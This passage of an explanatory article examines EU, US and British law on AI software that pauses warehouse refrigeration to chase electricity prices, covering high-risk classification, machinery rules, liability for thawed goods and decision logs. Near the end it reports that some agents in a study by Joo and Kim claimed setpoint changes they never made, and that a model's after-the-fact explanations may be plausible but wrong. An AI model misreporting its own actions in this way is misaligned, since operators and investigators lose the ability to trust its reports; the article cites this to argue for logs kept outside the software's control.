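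The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, before the amendments became law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a narrow gateway, in which a system must meet several conditions at once. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, requiring human sign-off would not take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on intended purpose rather than human involvement. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

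The other route covers AI that is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, when the product needs an outside assessment. These duties apply from 2 August 2028. The regulated products still include pressure equipment, which covers much industrial refrigeration plant. AI sold to prevent dangerous pressures could therefore be high-risk, while a price optimiser for the same plant probably would not be.

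Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors may keep selling new copies of the same model under the exemption. For software that changes every month, someone will have to decide which update counts as a significant design change.

An ordinary private warehouse that buys price-driven software is thus probably free of the high-risk duties, now and after 2028. Like any business using AI, however, it already has a duty to take measures to help its staff understand the technology, although the 2026 amendment makes clear that this does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

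### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It governs machines and safety components placed on the market, so its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. It requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. A price optimiser has no safety function, so it needs no such assessment. But a warehouse can take on a manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, in a way that creates a new hazard and requires new protective measures. Connecting software that stops and restarts an ammonia plant several times a day could arguably count as such a modification.

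Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade-union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to detect a person and does not brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

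Their concern about records is well founded, but the delay is shorter than "limbo" suggests. The AI Act's duties for machinery were due to apply in August 2027, and the new deadline is one year later. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply. Ståhl and Romani answer that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. Much will depend on whether the Commission meets its deadline.

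### The United States and Britain

In the United States, the duties most relevant to a cold store come from older safety law. Federal workplace rules on hazardous chemicals require plants with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of ammonia to review changes to their technology or procedures before making them. New software that pauses the compressors would normally need that review, whether or not it uses AI. A warehouse with less ammonia or another refrigerant may not be covered, but it still has a general duty to protect workers. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary.

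Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty covers an ordinary private warehouse, and the employer can't transfer it to a software vendor. Like the American rules, it mainly protects people, so it would apply to an ammonia leak but not to thawed food.

### Who answers for spoiled goods

If the warehouse owns the food, it bears the loss first and may then claim from its insurer or the vendor. If the food belongs to customers, they will normally claim from the warehouse. In American and English law, a business that stores other people's goods must take reasonable care of them, and it can't escape that duty by showing that the command came from software. Storage contracts often cap what the business has to pay.

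Whether the warehouse can recover the money from the vendor depends mostly on their contract, which may limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees. That could be far below €2 million. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it gives rights only to natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It would therefore not compensate a wholesaler for spoiled stock, though a patient injured by insulin that had become too warm might have a claim.

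These rules give the owner a reason to limit the software even where no AI law applies. They also make a log of what the software received and sent valuable as evidence. The vendor will blame a wrong stock figure, the warehouse will blame the optimiser, and neither can prove much without that log.

### Whether anyone can reconstruct the decision

Even companies that run power networks may lack such logs. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an October article in the trade publication Utility Dive, quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with Neubauer and colleagues, who list liability and auditability among the barriers to using learned controllers in buildings.

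Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The commission named misconfiguration, brittle behaviour and a lack of transparency among its concerns. The order opened an inquiry, so it is evidence of regulators' concerns, not of how often AI has failed. It applies to utilities, not to their customers' warehouses.

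Two records that EU law requires some cold stores to keep do not have to show why the compressors stopped. Stores for quick-frozen food must record the air temperature and keep the readings for at least a year. If a store trades electricity by algorithm in its own name, REMIT requires it to keep records of that trading for five years.

An investigator would need at least the following for every command:

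- the price, temperatures and stock figure that the software received, with their times
- the version of the software and its limits
- the command it sent, the gate's response and the value read back from the plant
- any approval, with the information that the approver saw

At one kilobyte a minute, the log would take up about half a gigabyte a year, so storage cost is not a good reason to go without it. The log should be outside the software's control, because some of Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they had never made.

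An engineer can usually reproduce a conventional optimiser's command by running the same version on the saved data. A language model may give a different answer to the same data, or its supplier may have withdrawn that version. If the engineer asks the model afterwards for its reasons, it generates new text, which may be plausible but wrong. The log can therefore show what a language model read and did, but often not why.

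An owner can test the log before granting any authority by picking a past pause at random and asking the vendor to reconstruct it from the log alone. A vendor that can't do this for a routine pause is unlikely to manage it after €2 million of food has thawed.
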